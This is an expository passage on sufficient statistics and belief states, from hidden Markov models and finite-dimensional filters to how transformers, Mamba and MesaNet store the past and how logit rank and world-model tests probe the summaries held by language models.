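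When a model has three hidden states, a predictor's belief about the current state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. A standard example is Mess3, a symmetric model with three symbols. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) describes how its causal states form a Sierpinski gasket, a triangle with smaller triangles missing at every scale.

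### Three measures of size

The number of hidden states is the size of the model needed to generate the data, and the number of causal states is how many kinds of past a perfect predictor must distinguish. The dimension of the set of summaries is how many real numbers it takes to specify one of them. Even if infinitely many beliefs are possible, a belief over N hidden states takes at most N−1 numbers to specify, because its probabilities sum to one.

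The dimension can be finite even when the number of hidden states is infinite. A generalized hidden Markov model keeps the formula for updating a belief but allows negative entries in the tables and in the vector b. The only requirements are that every string of symbols has a nonnegative probability and that the probabilities of all strings of the same length sum to one. The vector no longer lists the probabilities of hidden states, but it still determines the probability of every future.

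*Quantum theory in finite dimension cannot explain every general process* (Fanizza, Lumbreras and Winter, 2022) analyzes an older example of a source that needs such a model. After each letter a, the source emits a run of b's of length n with probability λⁿ·sin²(nα/2), where λ is at most 1/2, and otherwise goes straight to the next a. Once a run has started, the probability that it ends after exactly j more b's is a weighted sum of λʲ, λʲ·cos(jα) and λʲ·sin(jα), and the past affects only the three weights. One more number covers the moment just after an a, when the run may have length zero, so a vector of four numbers is enough.

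If α is an irrational multiple of π, no ordinary model with finitely many states generates this source. The slowest-fading oscillation in a finite model's run lengths must repeat after a whole number of steps, but the oscillation in this source never does.

To find the smallest possible vector, we make a table with a row for every past and a column for every future, and fill each cell with the probability of that past followed by that future. The rank of the table is the smallest dimension any generalized model can have. Fanizza and colleagues note that there is no comparably simple recipe for ordinary hidden Markov models.

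They also ask whether quantum mechanics can supply the missing finite models. The source with the oscillating runs has a quantum model built on a three-level system, but they construct other sources, also described by three-dimensional vectors, that have no finite quantum model. Riechers and colleagues use one of these, which they call the Moon process, in experiments on neural networks. Their Bloch Walk process requires infinitely many ordinary hidden states but only one qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. These models are quantum only in their algebra. The data are ordinary random symbols, and an ordinary computer can do the updating.

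| Source | Fewest hidden states | Causal states | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paired 1s, after the first 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Two states, staying with probability 0.9 | 2 | Infinitely many | 1 |
| Mess3 | 3 | Infinitely many | 2 |
| Runs of oscillating length | Infinitely many | Infinitely many | 3 |
| Bloch Walk | Infinitely many | Infinitely many | 2 |
| Moon | Infinitely many | Infinitely many | 2 |

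The dimensions in the last column are one less than the length of the vector because its probabilities must sum to 1. When there are uncountably many causal states, their entropy is infinite, so Jurgens and Crutchfield measure how fast the entropy grows as one distinguishes the states more finely. This rate can be a fraction when the states form a fractal, and is at most N−1 for a model with N hidden states.

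### Sources made of independent parts

Suppose a source consists of N parts, each with d hidden states. The parts have d^N combinations of states, so the joint belief takes d^N − 1 numbers. But if the observer can track each part separately, N(d−1) numbers are enough. For ten parts with three states each, this reduces the count from 59,048 to 20.

Separate tracking loses nothing if the parts are independent given the observed symbols. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) express this as a condition on the tables. For two parts, the probability that the first moves from i to j and the second from k to l, while the source emits x, must be a product of one factor for each part:

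T^(x) from (i, k) to (j, l) = U^(x)ᵢⱼ · V^(x)ₖₗ

The update multiplies the joint belief by this entry and sums over i and k. If the belief starts as a product bᵢ·cₖ, the sum splits into one factor that involves only b and U and another that involves only c and V, so the new belief is also a product.

Shai and colleagues built a source from five parts, each with a vector of length three. Every token encodes the outputs of all five parts. The joint vector varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while the separate vectors together vary in only 5 × 2 = 10. The separate vectors still suffice when the parts influence each other, as long as the influence passes through their outputs, which can be read from the token.

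The joint belief is the product of the separate beliefs. These products form a curved surface of N(d−1) dimensions within the larger space of joint beliefs. Because the surface is curved and a generalized model predicts using only weighted sums, the model may still need all d^N entries.

Factoring the belief into separate parts fails when a symbol links those parts. Suppose two switches each flip independently with probability 0.1 at every step, and the observer sees only whether they match. After a match, each switch is equally likely to be on or off, so separate beliefs give a 0.5 probability of another match, but the true probability is 0.82. The joint belief gives the right answer with three numbers. The causal state is smaller than both the joint and the separate beliefs, because the last observation is enough to predict the next ones.

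### Why the belief does not have to grow

The belief for the source with states A and B stays a single number however long the record becomes. This is consistent with the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which applies to independent observations that all depend on one fixed unknown with a continuous range. Here the observations depend on each other, and the relevant unknown is the current state, which has only two possible values.

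If the source never switches states, it is equivalent to a coin drawn from a bag of two, and one running total, the log-odds, is enough. If the source can switch, the observer adjusts the log-odds for a possible switch before adding each new piece of evidence, so the summary is still a single number. This remains true if each state emits Fisher's crossings, centered at 0 in one state and at 1 in the other.

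The observer in these examples knows the model. An observer who must also learn the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 from the data again has unknowns that are fixed and continuous. If the states were visible, counts of the transitions and emissions would be enough. With hidden states, the likelihood is a sum over every path the source could have taken, and in general it does not reduce to a fixed list of totals.

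### Continuous hidden states

A hidden state can also be a continuous quantity, such as the position of a ship. The belief is then a curve, which could take infinitely many numbers to describe. Calculating this curve from the observations is called filtering. A filter is finite-dimensional if the belief always stays within a family of curves that a fixed number of parameters can describe.

The Kalman filter is the standard example. In a simple version, the hidden position is multiplied by a constant C at each step and then shifted by a normal random amount with variance σ². The instrument reads the position with a normal error of variance 1. If the belief starts as a normal distribution, it stays normal, with mean m and variance s². Before the next reading y, the variance grows to v = σ² + C²s². The reading then changes the mean and variance to

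m′ = (C·m + v·y)/(1 + v) and s′² = v/(1 + v)

If C = 1, σ² = 1 and the starting belief has mean 0 and variance 1, a reading of 3 moves the mean to 2, and a reading of 0 after that moves it to 0.75. The variance goes from 1 to 0.667 to 0.625 and settles at about 0.618. These values don't depend on the readings, so the observer only has to keep the mean and the time. If σ² = 0 and C = 1, the position never changes, and the filter reduces to the usual running average.

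Few other models allow a filter of fixed size. *Sufficient conditions for finite dimensionality of filters in discrete time* (Runggaldier and Spizzichino, 2001) cites a 1981 result by Günther Sawitzki and a later one by Marco Ferrante and Runggaldier. Under regularity conditions, a finite-dimensional filter can exist only if the observations, given the hidden state, form an exponential family. The beliefs then form an exponential family too. This is close to the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which covers the special case where the hidden state never changes. If the ship's instrument made errors like Fisher's crossings, the observer could not use a filter of fixed size.

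Ferrante (1991), in *On Finite Dimensional Filtering In Discrete-time*, proved that it must also be possible to write the update as a sum of two terms, one that depends only on the old summary and one that depends only on the new observation. The running totals of an exponential family have this form, but a filter may transform the old total before adding to it.

Even when the observations come from an exponential family, the hidden state's movement between readings can make the belief too complex for a fixed-size summary. Suppose the instrument's errors are normal, but the hidden position jumps up or down by exactly one unit at each step, with equal probability. A belief that starts as a single bell curve becomes a blend of two after one step and four after two, and the number of curves keeps growing. *Projection based dimensionality reduction for measure valued evolution equations in statistical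 manifolds* (2016) identifies the same difficulty for hidden states that move continuously between readings. Bayes's rule can be exact within a suitable exponential family, but the movement takes the belief out of that family.

Runggaldier and Spizzichino therefore start by choosing an exponential family for the observations and a rule for updating the parameters, then look for a law of motion that makes the rule exact. This recovers the Kalman filter and also yields less natural models. In one of these, each observation y is a waiting time and the hidden state x is the rate of events. The belief about x is always a gamma distribution, with a density proportional to x^α·e^(−rx). Each observation changes r to √(2r) + y and doubles α. For this rule to be exact, the hidden rate has to follow a different law of motion at every step.

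The situation is similar in continuous time. Brigo (1997), in *A finite dimensional filter with exponential conditional density*, says that exact filters are generally infinite-dimensional and lists the Kalman, Beneš and Daum filters as the main exceptions. Brigo constructs others by fixing an exponential family first and then choosing the hidden state's drift to suit it.

The observer can sometimes calculate the belief exactly even when the summary has no fixed size. Chaleyat-Maurel and Genon-Catalot, in *Computable infinite dimensional filters with applications to discretized diffusion processes*, give conditions under which the belief is always a mixture of finitely many standard curves. The number of curves can change at each step, so the observer may have to store more and more numbers, but each has an explicit formula.

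## Sizing an approximate summary and the memory that holds it

An exact summary can hold far more than a predictor needs. For Fisher's crossings, it is the whole sorted sample, and for many continuous hidden states, it keeps growing. Real predictors make errors and store numbers to finite precision, so a more practical measure is the number of bits a summary needs if it can lose up to a small amount ε of the information about its target.

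### Half a logarithm per parameter

After 1,000 coin flips, the number of heads has 1,001 possible values and takes 10 bits to store. If every bias was equally likely at the start, only about 4.4 of those bits are information about the bias. The rest is chance, since another 1,000 flips of the same coin would give a slightly different count.

Rounding the count therefore loses little precision. In 1,000 flips of a fair coin, the number of heads typically differs from its expected value by about 16 (one standard error). Rounding to the nearest 16 leaves at most 64 values, which fit in 6 bits, and loses about as much precision as discarding 8 percent of the flips. With 4,000 flips the standard error is about 32 heads, so a count rounded to the nearest 32 fits in 7 bits, while the exact count needs 12. Quadrupling the data adds two bits to the exact count but only one to the rounded count.

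The same reasoning works for any smooth model with k parameters. A sample of n observations usually determines each parameter to within a multiple of 1/√n. We can lay a grid with spacing t/√n over the possible parameter values and store the grid point nearest to the best estimate. Moving a parameter by δ changes the distribution of one observation by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about Jδ²/2 in natural-log units. Here J is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution depends on the parameter. Over n observations the divergence is nJδ²/2, and with δ = t/√n this equals Jt²/2, which does not grow with n. The number of grid points is proportional to n^(k/2), so storing one of them takes

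(k/2)·log₂ n + constant

bits. For 1,000 normal observations with unknown μ and σ, k is 2 and the first term is about 10 bits. If the possible means span 20 standard deviations and we know σ to within a factor of four, a spacing of one standard error brings the total to about 15 bits. The raw data, at 16 bits per observation, take 16,000.

Hayashi and Tan (2016), in *Minimum Rates of Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, prove that this is the right rate. They ask how many values a memory must distinguish for a decoder to generate new data sets with nearly the same distribution as the original. For a die with K faces, the exact counts take about (K−1)·log₂ n bits, and an approximate summary takes half as many. For exponential families, their method rounds the averages of the data functions. The decoder then picks at random among the exact averages that round to the stored value and generates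 a data set with that average. The error shrinks to zero as the sample grows and the rounding gets finer. A simpler decoder draws fresh data as if the rounded best estimate were the true parameter, and their bound on its error approaches k/2 natural-log units instead of zero.

Accepting a larger error hardly shortens the summary, because the tolerance ε affects only the constant term in its length. If the number of bits grows as c log₂ n with c < k/2, the divergence cannot stay below any fixed limit as the sample grows.

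The result also covers smooth families outside the exponential class. If the center of the crossings lies in a known interval, an approximate summary of n crossings needs only about ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant. For 1,000 crossings, that is roughly 5 bits plus the constant, whereas the smallest exact summary is all 1,000 numbers, sorted.

Hayashi and Tan's encoder reads the whole sample before it rounds, but a predictor that rounds after every observation can fail badly. If the stored count is 160 and the next flip is heads, the new count of 161 rounds back to 160, so the stored count never rises. Keeping the exact count avoids this but takes 4 more bits.

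### Predictive information

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define a measure of what there is to keep that does not assume a model with parameters. The predictive information of a source is the mutual information between n past observations and the entire future. If S(n) is the entropy of n observations, the information that n past observations carry about the next m is

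S(n) + S(m) − S(n+m)

Any part of the entropy S that grows in proportion to the length n cancels out of the predictive information. Pure noise adds to S at a constant rate, so it contributes nothing to prediction. The remaining part grows more slowly than n, so as a record of a noisy source gets longer, the share of its information that is predictive approaches zero.

To show how sources can differ, Bialek and colleagues simulated three chains of a billion binary spins. In the first, neighboring spins influenced each other with constant strength. In the second, that strength changed at random every 400,000 spins, so an observer could learn its current value from the data. In the third, spins also influenced distant spins, and there were many separate strengths to learn. The total entropy grew almost linearly for all three chains. After subtracting the linear part, the remainder was constant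 for the first chain, grew logarithmically for the second and grew as a power law for the third.

By the data-processing inequality, a summary that keeps all the predictive information must hold at least that many bits.

| Growth of predictive information | Example | Minimum after 1,000 observations | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Two hidden states, staying with probability 0.9 | At most 1 bit | At most 1 bit |
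| Logarithmic | Two unknown smooth parameters | 10 bits plus a constant | 20 bits plus the same constant |
| Power law | Smooth density of unknown shape | About 23 bits | About 720 bits |

The logarithmic case reproduces the rule of half a logarithm per parameter, because learning a parameter to within 1/√n yields about log₂ √n, or ½ log₂ n, bits. In the power-law example, the observations lie in a fixed range and the unknown density can have any smooth shape. More data reveal finer detail, so the number of quantities worth estimating grows roughly as √n. The figures assume a range as long as the density's smoothness scale.

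A perfect summary may need more than these minimums. The source with two hidden states, for example, has infinitely many causal states. But a summary of fixed size is enough if small errors are acceptable, because the influence of the source's past states fades. Each time the observer allows for a possible change of state, any error in the log-odds shrinks by at least a fifth. If the observer also rounds the log-odds by at most 0.01 at each step, the accumulated error never exceeds 0.05. Rounding this finely takes about 180 values to cover the whole range of beliefs, so 8 bits are enough for a record of any length. The predicted probability of the next symbol is then never off by more than 0.01.

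### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck describes the whole trade-off between the size of a summary and the quality of its predictions. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek gave the method its name. In the form that Domb uses, we choose a summary W of the data X to

minimize I(X;W) subject to I(X;Y|W) ≤ ε

where Y is the target. The quantity I(X;W) is the number of bits that W keeps about the data, and I(X;Y|W) is the information about Y that the data contain but W lacks. This loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the best prediction given X to the best prediction given W. It is therefore the extra log loss from seeing only the summary.

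For example, take the four equally common contexts from earlier, where the minimal sufficient statistic is a one-bit label that records whether heads follows three times in four or one time in four. Between keeping the label and keeping nothing, the best summaries record the label with some probability of error:

| Summary | Bits kept about the context | Prediction lost, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.189 |
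| Label, wrong 11 percent of the time | 0.5 | 0.076 |
| Label, wrong 1 percent of the time | 0.92 | 0.008 |
| Correct label | 1 | 0 |
| Full context | 2 | 0 |

Exact sufficiency corresponds to ε = 0, and the minimal sufficient statistic is the smallest summary that achieves it. The last steps toward it add the least predictive information per bit stored. Going from 0.92 bits to 1 adds only 0.008 bits of predictive information, while the first half bit adds 0.113.

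Deliberately recording wrong labels may seem odd. A single noisy label still takes one bit to store, and the savings appear only when someone compresses many labels together. Domb notes that the best summaries between the two ends of the curve generally involve this kind of randomness. They assign a context to a value w with probability proportional to

p(w) · exp( −β · divergence )

where the divergence runs from the prediction given the context to the prediction given w, and β sets how much a bit of prediction is worth. As β grows, the assignment approaches the exact grouping by predictive distribution.

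Bialek and colleagues apply the bottleneck to time, with the past as X and the future as Y. They expect that no compression of the past keeps all the predictive information, except in special cases such as models with sufficient statistics of fixed size.

A small ε guarantees good predictions only if the predictor can use everything in the summary. Wang and Dai therefore split a predictor's excess loss into three parts, according to its cause: information missing from the summary, information in the summary that the chosen type of model cannot use, and the gap between the trained model and the best model of that type. Packing a whole context into the digits of one number makes the first part zero but could make the second very large.

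### How fast the requirement grows for text

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how well four open language models predict the next token as the context gets longer. On web text, the code length, measured in average bits per character, kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters. On poems, it seemed to level off. Bialek and colleagues had earlier shown that the gap between the current code length and its eventual limit is the rate at which predictive information grows. The continued fall at 10,000 characters therefore suggests that a predictor of web text can still improve by remembering more.

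It is harder to tell which kind of growth this is. The growth is logarithmic if the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and it follows a power law if the gap shrinks more slowly, for example as 1/√n. Nobody can measure the gap directly because the eventual limit is unknown.

*L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) avoids the limit by comparing how well a model predicts the second half of a text with and without the first, which gives an estimate of the information the first half carries about the second. Using a Llama model with 405 billion parameters on old books and Wikipedia, the paper found that this information grows as a power of the text's length over thousands of tokens. But the method requires the model's probabilities to be close to the true ones, and earlier estimates of the exponent range from about 0.5 to 0.95. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models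 and Natural Language* (2026) instead finds that entropy growth in natural language is compatible with a power of the logarithm at the lengths it could measure. So the evidence favors a memory requirement that grows with the length of the text, but does not settle how fast.

### Fixed states and attention caches

A recurrent network carries a state of fixed size from one token to the next. State-space models such as Mamba are recurrent networks whose new state is a linear function of the old one, which makes them faster to train. A transformer's memory grows with each token, because each attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector at every position and caches both. For a later token, the layer computes a query, compares it with every stored key and averages the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match the query best.

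With this cache, no single vector has to summarize the whole past, whereas in a recurrent network everything that affects later predictions has to pass through the state. Chen and colleagues show that, apart from the current token, the information a model can carry from past to future is at most the number of entries in its memory times the bits per entry. If the predictive information of text grows without limit, any fixed-size state eventually becomes too small, while the cache grows in proportion to the text and has more capacity than it needs.

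How soon this happens depends on the kind of growth. If the source has two unknown parameters, 1,000 bits are enough for roughly 2^1000 observations. Copying takes much more memory. A network that reads a string of random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 and must then repeat it needs 15.6 bits per token, so a state of one million bits can hold at most about 64,000 tokens, however well the network is trained. A transformer can copy by finding where the last few tokens it produced occur in the original string and outputting the token that follows. This works as long as that sequence occurs only once in the string.

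Chen and colleagues also compared trained networks on books, using contexts of 4,096 tokens. A transformer with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million did about equally well early in the text, but the transformer did better later. A Mamba model with 790 million parameters did better than a transformer with 355 million early in the text, but only matched it at late positions.

These results are in the direction the bound predicts, but the bound probably does not explain them. With a vocabulary of 50,000, storing all 4,096 tokens word for word takes about 64,000 bits. A state of 10,000 numbers at 16 bits each holds 160,000 bits. For any state at least that large, the difference must come from what the network learns to store and retrieve, not from a lack of space. Chen and colleagues caution against calling Mamba inferior, since a larger Mamba model can still use fewer computing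 resources on long texts than a smaller transformer.

### What a running total can hold

How a network updates its memory can limit what it computes as much as the memory's size does. A network can keep the largest of n numbers in one number by replacing the stored value whenever a larger one arrives. But if it can only add up a continuous vector of features φ(x) for each number x between 0 and 1, and must compute the largest number from the total, the total needs at least n entries.

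To see why, suppose we read the largest number off the total, subtract its features from the total and add φ(0). The result is the total for the same sample with its largest number replaced by 0, so reading off the largest number again gives the second largest in the original sample. Repeating this recovers the whole sample. The total is therefore a continuous, one-to-one function of the sorted sample, and the output of such a function cannot have fewer than n dimensions. The proof of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem uses the same fact about dimensions.

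Allowing a small error again changes the answer, because one entry is then enough. If φ(x) = e^(500x), the logarithm of the total, divided by 500, exceeds the largest of 1,000 numbers by at most 0.014. The total fits in an ordinary 64-bit number.

### Layers that store a running regression

Some recent networks use running totals that are sufficient statistics by design. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, describe a layer that treats the keys and values so far as data for a regression, and finds the linear map that best predicts each value from its key. For this it stores two matrices,

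G = Σ v·kᵀ and H = Σ k·kᵀ

where v and k are the value and key at each position and kᵀ is the key written as a row. Given a query q, the layer returns G(H + Λ)⁻¹q, where Λ is a fixed penalty that keeps the map from becoming too large.

If keys and values are single numbers and the (key, value) pairs so far are (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7), then the sum of key times value is G = 2 + 6 + 21 = 29, and the sum of squared keys is H = 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. With a penalty of 1, the best slope is 29/(14 + 1), or about 1.93, so a query of 2 returns about 3.87. Each new pair just adds a term to each sum. If the values are a linear function of the keys plus normal noise of known size, G and H are sufficient for the unknown linear map, however many pairs there are.

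If keys and values have 128 entries each, the two matrices together hold 32,768 numbers. An attention cache of the same width stores 256 numbers per token, so it exceeds that size after 128 tokens.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained models with up to a billion parameters. On average, their recurrent design predicted held-out text better than several other recurrent designs and a transformer with the same overall structure. Its advantage over the transformer came from early tokens. The transformer predicted later tokens better and was also better at recalling specific items from the context. We would expect this if G and H keep the overall relation between keys and values but lose detail about individual pairs. G and H are sufficient for the regression inside the layer, but they need not be sufficient for predicting text, which does not come from a linear regression.

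The layer can also multiply the old totals by a number below one before adding a new pair, so that old data fade. *Gated KalmaNet* (2025) derives similar fading from a weighted regression, and describes the fixed-size state of such models as a lossy compression of all the tokens so far. Fading would be a mistake for the rows of a table, because their order is irrelevant. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) therefore tests a layer whose state is the regression solution, which is the same for every ordering of the data.

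These layers take more computation than simpler recurrent ones. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) points out that the classical method, which updates the exact solution one observation at a time, is hard to run in parallel. MesaNet instead solves the equations for each query by successive approximation, using 15 or 30 steps in the speed tests.

### Training a transformer to compress

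One can also keep the transformer's cache but train its final vector to be a sufficient summary. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* adds a small network that predicts the embedding at the next position from the current embedding and the next token. The paper proves that if both this prediction and the next-token prediction are perfect, the embedding is a belief state. This is because, as in a recurrent network, each embedding can be calculated from the previous one and the new token. The proof covers only this ideal case, so how much a real model gains has to be measured.

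One experiment used random taxi routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. A perfect summary would record the current intersection and the destination. Each is one of 4,580 intersections, so together they take about 24 bits.

| Training target | Valid routes | Same continuation from the same place | Effective rank | Valid routes after detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85.0% |
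| Several tokens at once | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95.0% |
| Next token and next embedding | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95.0% |

The effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which the embeddings vary. It does not measure how much the model remembers, though the paper treats a low rank as a sign of a compact world-model. Training on several tokens cut the rank from 160 to 58 without making the model more likely to treat two routes to the same place alike. The more direct evidence is how often two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, led to the same continuation. That rate rose from 0.65 to 0.71, where a perfect summary would score 1.

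The gains were larger on an arithmetic puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 33 percent with ordinary training to 55 percent when the small network predicted one step ahead and 59 percent when it predicted eight steps ahead. Training on eight additional tokens at once reached 57 percent, so looking further ahead accounts for much of the improvement.

For ordinary text the benefits were modest. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with predictions two steps ahead, averaged 59.2 percent accuracy on standard tests, compared with 58.8 percent for ordinary training. Next-token prediction on held-out text from the training source became slightly worse, by about 0.05 bits per token. The clearest gain was in speed, because the small network can draft several tokens for the transformer to check at once, which made text generation up to 3.3 times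 as fast.

Another experiment in the paper tested whether the small network could keep working without the transformer's cache. The task was to track a series of rearrangements of five items, where the history reduces to one of 60 arrangements, or about 6 bits. Both networks were trained on sequences of 12 steps. On sequences of 36 steps, the two-layer transformer failed, but the small network, which took only its starting state from the transformer, stayed more than 95 percent accurate.

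## Testing a model's outputs for the summary

Someone who can only query a model can still learn something about its summary. If two pasts lead to different predictions for some continuation, the network has kept something that distinguishes them. If the predictions agree for every continuation, the two pasts are in the same causal state of the model, even if the network stores other differences between them. Nobody can try every continuation, so practical tests look for structure in a sample.

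### The rank of a table of predictions

A model's score for a next token y after a context x is the dot product f(x)·g(y). A table of these scores, with a row for each context and a column for each token, therefore has rank at most equal to the number of entries in the embedding. Yang and colleagues named this limit the softmax bottleneck in 2017. If the embedding has 2,048 entries, the scores for 50,000 tokens can vary in only 2,048 dimensions.

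Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, asked whether something similar holds for longer futures. A vector φ(h) might summarize the past h so well that the probability of any future f is proportional to exp( φ(h)·ψ(f) ), where ψ(f) depends only on the future. To test this, they built a matrix with a row for each past h and a column for each pair of a future f and a next token z. Each entry is the log-probability of z after h followed by f, minus the average log-probability of all tokens at that point. A model has logit rank d if no such matrix has a rank above d.

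As a small example, take a source that emits U or D, where the log-odds of U equal a running score. The score starts at 0. After each symbol it halves, then goes up by 1 if the symbol was U or down by 1 if it was D. The table gives the log-odds that the next symbol is U. (With two tokens, the entries in Golowich and colleagues' matrix are plus or minus half of these, so the rank is the same.)

| Past | Score | No future | Future U | Future D |
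|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| U, U | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | −0.25 |

The row for the past U, U is 1.25 times the row for U minus 0.25 times the row for D, so the rank is 2. Adding more pasts and futures never raises the rank, because a future of n symbols divides the old score s by 2ⁿ and adds an amount c that depends only on the future. Every entry is therefore s/2ⁿ + c, which equals φ(h)·ψ(f) with φ(h) = (s, 1) and ψ(f) = (1/2ⁿ, c).

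As with the softmax rule for one token, φ(h) acts as the natural parameter of an exponential family over what comes next. Unlike the natural parameter in the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, it also summarizes the data so far. But low logit rank gives the exponential form only for one token at a time. The probability of a longer future also includes a normalizing term for each step, which depends jointly on the past and the future.

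The logit rank can be much larger than the size of the summary. For the bag with one heads-heavy and one tails-heavy coin, the number of heads minus the number of tails is a sufficient summary, and the table of probabilities has rank 2. The log-odds of heads are 0, 0.51, 0.85, 1.01 and 1.07 for leads of zero to four heads. A table of these log-odds for leads of 0, 1 and 2 in both the past and the future already has rank 3, and the rank grows without limit as the table grows. The ranks differ because averaging over the two coins is a linear operation on probabilities but not on their logarithms.

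### Networks with exactly low rank

An input-switched affine network is a simple recurrent network that Foerster and colleagues proposed in 2017 because it is easy to interpret. It keeps a vector x, applies a softmax to Bx to predict the next token, and multiplies x by a matrix A_z when token z arrives. The source with the running score is such a network, with vector (s, 1). The matrix for U turns this vector into (s/2 + 1, 1).

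Golowich and colleagues prove that such a network with d numbers in its state can reproduce a model exactly if and only if the model's logit matrix has rank at most d for every split of the text into past and future. The network's matrices may differ from one position to the next. Such a network's logit matrix has rank at most d because every prediction after h followed by f is a linear function of the state after h, which has only d numbers.

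For the other half, we choose d pasts whose rows span all the others, and describe any past h by its weights on those rows. When token z arrives, the row for h followed by z is the same weighted sum of the rows for the chosen pasts followed by z. Each of those rows is a weighted sum of d rows chosen for the next position, so one matrix multiplication updates the weights. The d weights are enough to predict the whole future. A belief over hidden states also updates through a matrix for each symbol, but it gives probabilities directly, while these weights give their logarithms.

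A small state can be hard to learn. According to *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), even models of logit rank 2 can express noisy parity, which most researchers believe no efficient algorithm can learn from samples.

### The rank of real models

Golowich and colleagues tested OLMo models with about 1 and 7 billion parameters, along with Llama, Gemma and Mamba models with 1 to 1.4 billion. They took pasts and futures from Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code. The largest matrices had about 10,000 pasts and 10,000 futures, with the 50 most likely next tokens for each future.

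Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its singular values are their sizes in decreasing order. A matrix of rank 100 has exactly 100 nonzero singular values, but the matrices from trained models have no such cutoff. For OLMo-7b, the i-th singular value falls roughly as i^(−0.536), and most of the other models and data sets also gave decay exponents slightly above 1/2.

If the singular values decay with an exponent above 1/2, their squares have a finite sum, so for any chosen relative error, a fixed rank is enough however large the matrix is. Below 1/2, a small error requires a rank that grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. For a matrix of all possible texts, the required rank would then grow exponentially with the length of the texts.

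But a fixed rank can still be very large. With an exponent of 0.536, the relative error in a matrix of unlimited size falls as the rank to the power −0.036, so halving the error requires a rank more than 200 million times as large. The extrapolation is also uncertain, because the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrices grow, and 0.536 is not far above the threshold of 0.5.

In the later paper's measurements of OLMo2-1b, the average absolute error falls roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so raising the rank from 5 to 500 removes only about 37 percent of the error. Golowich and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can learn any model of approximately low logit rank by querying its logits, but their proof works only if the error falls much faster than this.

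The power law shows that some directions matter much more than others, and that an approximation with a few hundred dimensions captures part of the model's behavior. It does not give a definite size for the model's summary. How good an approximation has to be depends on its use, because a direction that contributes little on average may determine the prediction in a rare but important context.

A good fit to a smooth curve is weak evidence without a baseline. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) fits a curve to the logits after a single context, sorted by size. The fit generally improves as the curve covers more of the sorted logits, but so does a fit to sorted random numbers. The baselines for the logit matrix, however, differ from trained models. A matrix of independent random numbers has singular values of nearly equal size, and OLMo-1b before any training gave an exponent of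 about 0.374, below the dividing line. The error of a low-rank approximation drops sharply early in training, then slowly rises toward its final value.

The softmax bottleneck cannot explain the result. Suppose a model gives every token the same score, except that it raises the score of one token whenever the second half of the text exactly repeats the first. Its table for single next tokens has rank 1. But if we use 10,000 different strings of equal length as both pasts and futures, each row of the resulting table has one nonzero entry, where the future equals the past, so the rank is 10,000.

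Golowich and colleagues also made the futures meaningless by shuffling tokens among all of them. Pasts related by a weighted sum under the real futures mostly kept that relation under the meaningless ones. The relations therefore seem to depend on the pasts rather than on the particular futures sampled.

### Do equivalent pasts get the same continuations?

The rank test requires no theory of the source. When the true states are known, we can test more directly whether the model groups pasts correctly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) for sources with finitely many states, where some tokens are illegal in some states and each legal token determines the next state. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, states that in the smallest machine that describes such a source, any two states differ in which sequences can follow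 them. Causal states are distinguished in the same way, but by the probabilities of the sequences that follow rather than by which sequences are allowed.

Checking only whether a model's next token is legal can fail to reveal that the model ignores the state of the game. Suppose two players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 disks, until the board is full. A model that always gives each column probability 1/7 has no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are rarely full.

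Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. They count a continuation as allowed by the model if the model gives every token in it a probability above 1 percent. To test compression, they take two pasts that lead to the same state and check that the model allows the same continuations after both. To test distinction, they take two pasts that lead to different states and find the shortest continuations that only one of the states allows. Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the model allows after one past but not the other.

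The researchers trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, where the state is again the current intersection plus the destination. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. To test the models on detours, they sometimes replaced a model's turn with a random legal one.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 75% |
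|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

In all three models, the most likely next turn was legal almost 100 percent of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, the map contained streets with impossible directions. A map reconstructed from true routes, with random errors added at the same rate as the model's errors, was much closer to the real one.

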